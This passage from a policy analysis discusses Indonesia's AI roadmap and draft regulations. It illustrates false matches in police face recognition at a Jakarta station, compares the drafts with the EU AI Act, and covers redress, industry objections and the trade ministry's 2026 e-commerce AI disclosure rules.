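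The roadmap's purpose is closer to Djafar's "industrial ecosystem" than to his risk categories or institutions. Its drafters want Indonesia to develop AI as well as use it, and Nezar said they chose a short period so that the government could adjust its policies as the technology changes, according to Antara News' *AI Roadmap designed for 5-year period to track tech change* (2026). The ministry's white paper on the roadmap makes the state budget the main source of funding, according to Universitas Gadjah Mada.

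Principles, risk classes and oversight were already standard parts of AI policy abroad, and the ministry could have taken them from the AI Act. Their presence in both ELSAM's list and the drafts is therefore not evidence that ELSAM influenced the drafts. The coalition paper names EngageMedia, ICT Watch and SAFEnet, but not ELSAM, as civil society members of the roadmap's working groups.

### An illustration: police face recognition

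Suppose the police install cameras at a Jakarta railway station and compare every passing face with a list of wanted people. The software wrongly matches a commuter to a robbery suspect. Officers arrest him, and he spends a night in a cell before his fingerprints clear him. A similar error occurred in April 2022, when Jakarta police wrongly named a man as a suspect in the beating of the lecturer Ade Armando after a face recognition match. They later cleared him.

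Even accurate software would produce many false matches at a busy station. If 100,000 people pass each day, ten of them are wanted, and the software wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand, it will flag about 100 innocent people daily. If it also recognises nine of the ten wanted people, only about one alert in twelve will be correct.

The AI Act bans police from using real-time face recognition in public, with exceptions such as finding missing people, preventing terrorist attacks and locating suspects in serious crimes. Even then, police normally need prior approval from a court or independent authority for each use. The Indonesian draft gives a similar example of unacceptable risk, but only where police have no legal basis for monitoring people's movements. If they have one, the system would presumably be high-risk, since it uses biometric data for law enforcement.

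The risk class therefore depends on what counts as a legal basis. The PDP Law bans using cameras in public places to identify people, except to prevent crime and enforce the law. The police could argue that this exception is a sufficient legal basis. A critic could reply that an exception to a data protection rule doesn't permit scanning everyone at a station. ELSAM's reported proposals don't settle the question.

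Under the draft, each institution monitors AI in its own sector, so the police might assess their own cameras. The monitoring rules also exempt strategic and sensitive matters of national defence and security, and the police could argue that this exemption covers them because the constitution makes them responsible for security and public order. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice finds no dedicated binding rules on AI in Indonesian criminal proceedings and no mandatory training for those who use it. An officer who must check over a hundred alerts a day without training may well approve most of them. An outside supervisor could inspect the error rate and the watchlist, and suspend the system if officers were arresting people on a match alone.

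**Redress.** The commuter can already ask a court to review his arrest in a pretrial hearing and can seek compensation. The PDP Law also lets people sue over unlawful processing of their data, although it suspends their right to object to automated decisions where law enforcement requires this. He would struggle to prove his case, since the police may not tell him that software chose him. The coalition's presumption of liability might not help him, because he is not a consumer and the police did not sell him anything. A rule requiring the police to disclose the match, remove him from the list and compensate him for the error would help him more than any change to the system's risk class.

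### Industry's objections and the e-commerce rules

Juwita reported that large US technology companies were putting pressure on the government as the two regulations neared their launch. The coalition paper cites a more specific objection to strict liability from the European trade association EuroCommerce, that the EU's new product liability rules do not allow for customers who misuse an AI system. This is a fair objection to making developers pay for every harm, but a weaker one against a presumption of liability, since a company could avoid liability by proving that it was not at fault.

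The government shares some of industry's caution. Nezar said in October 2026 that the government needed to map developments first so that regulation would not become "overly burdensome". In November a senior ministry official, Edwin Hidayat Abdullah, said that the government regulates a market only when it fails, according to Antara News' *Indonesia stresses tailored approach for digital economy regulations* (2026). Edwin was discussing the digital economy in general, but his test would still allow a good deal of AI regulation. A borrower who cannot see why a model rejected her lacks information, which economists treat as a common cause of market failure. The test gives little guidance on police cameras, because they are not part of a market.

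Meanwhile, the trade ministry has issued binding AI rules for its own sector. Morrison Foerster reports that the ministry's Regulation No. 19 of 2026, in force since 8 June, requires online businesses to tell consumers when AI has generated, displayed, recommended or promoted goods or services, and to make sure that AI-generated information is accurate. Platform operators must have internal AI governance in proportion to the risk, and must give people a way to complain about AI-generated information or recommendations or have them corrected.

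These rules show that an existing regulator can act before a general framework is ready. They also give consumers a way to complain, though to the platform rather than an independent body. But they apply to a field where the stakes are often low. The draft ethics regulation lists shopping recommendations as an example of low-risk AI, yet Indonesia now has binding rules for them while the police can use face recognition without any AI-specific rules.
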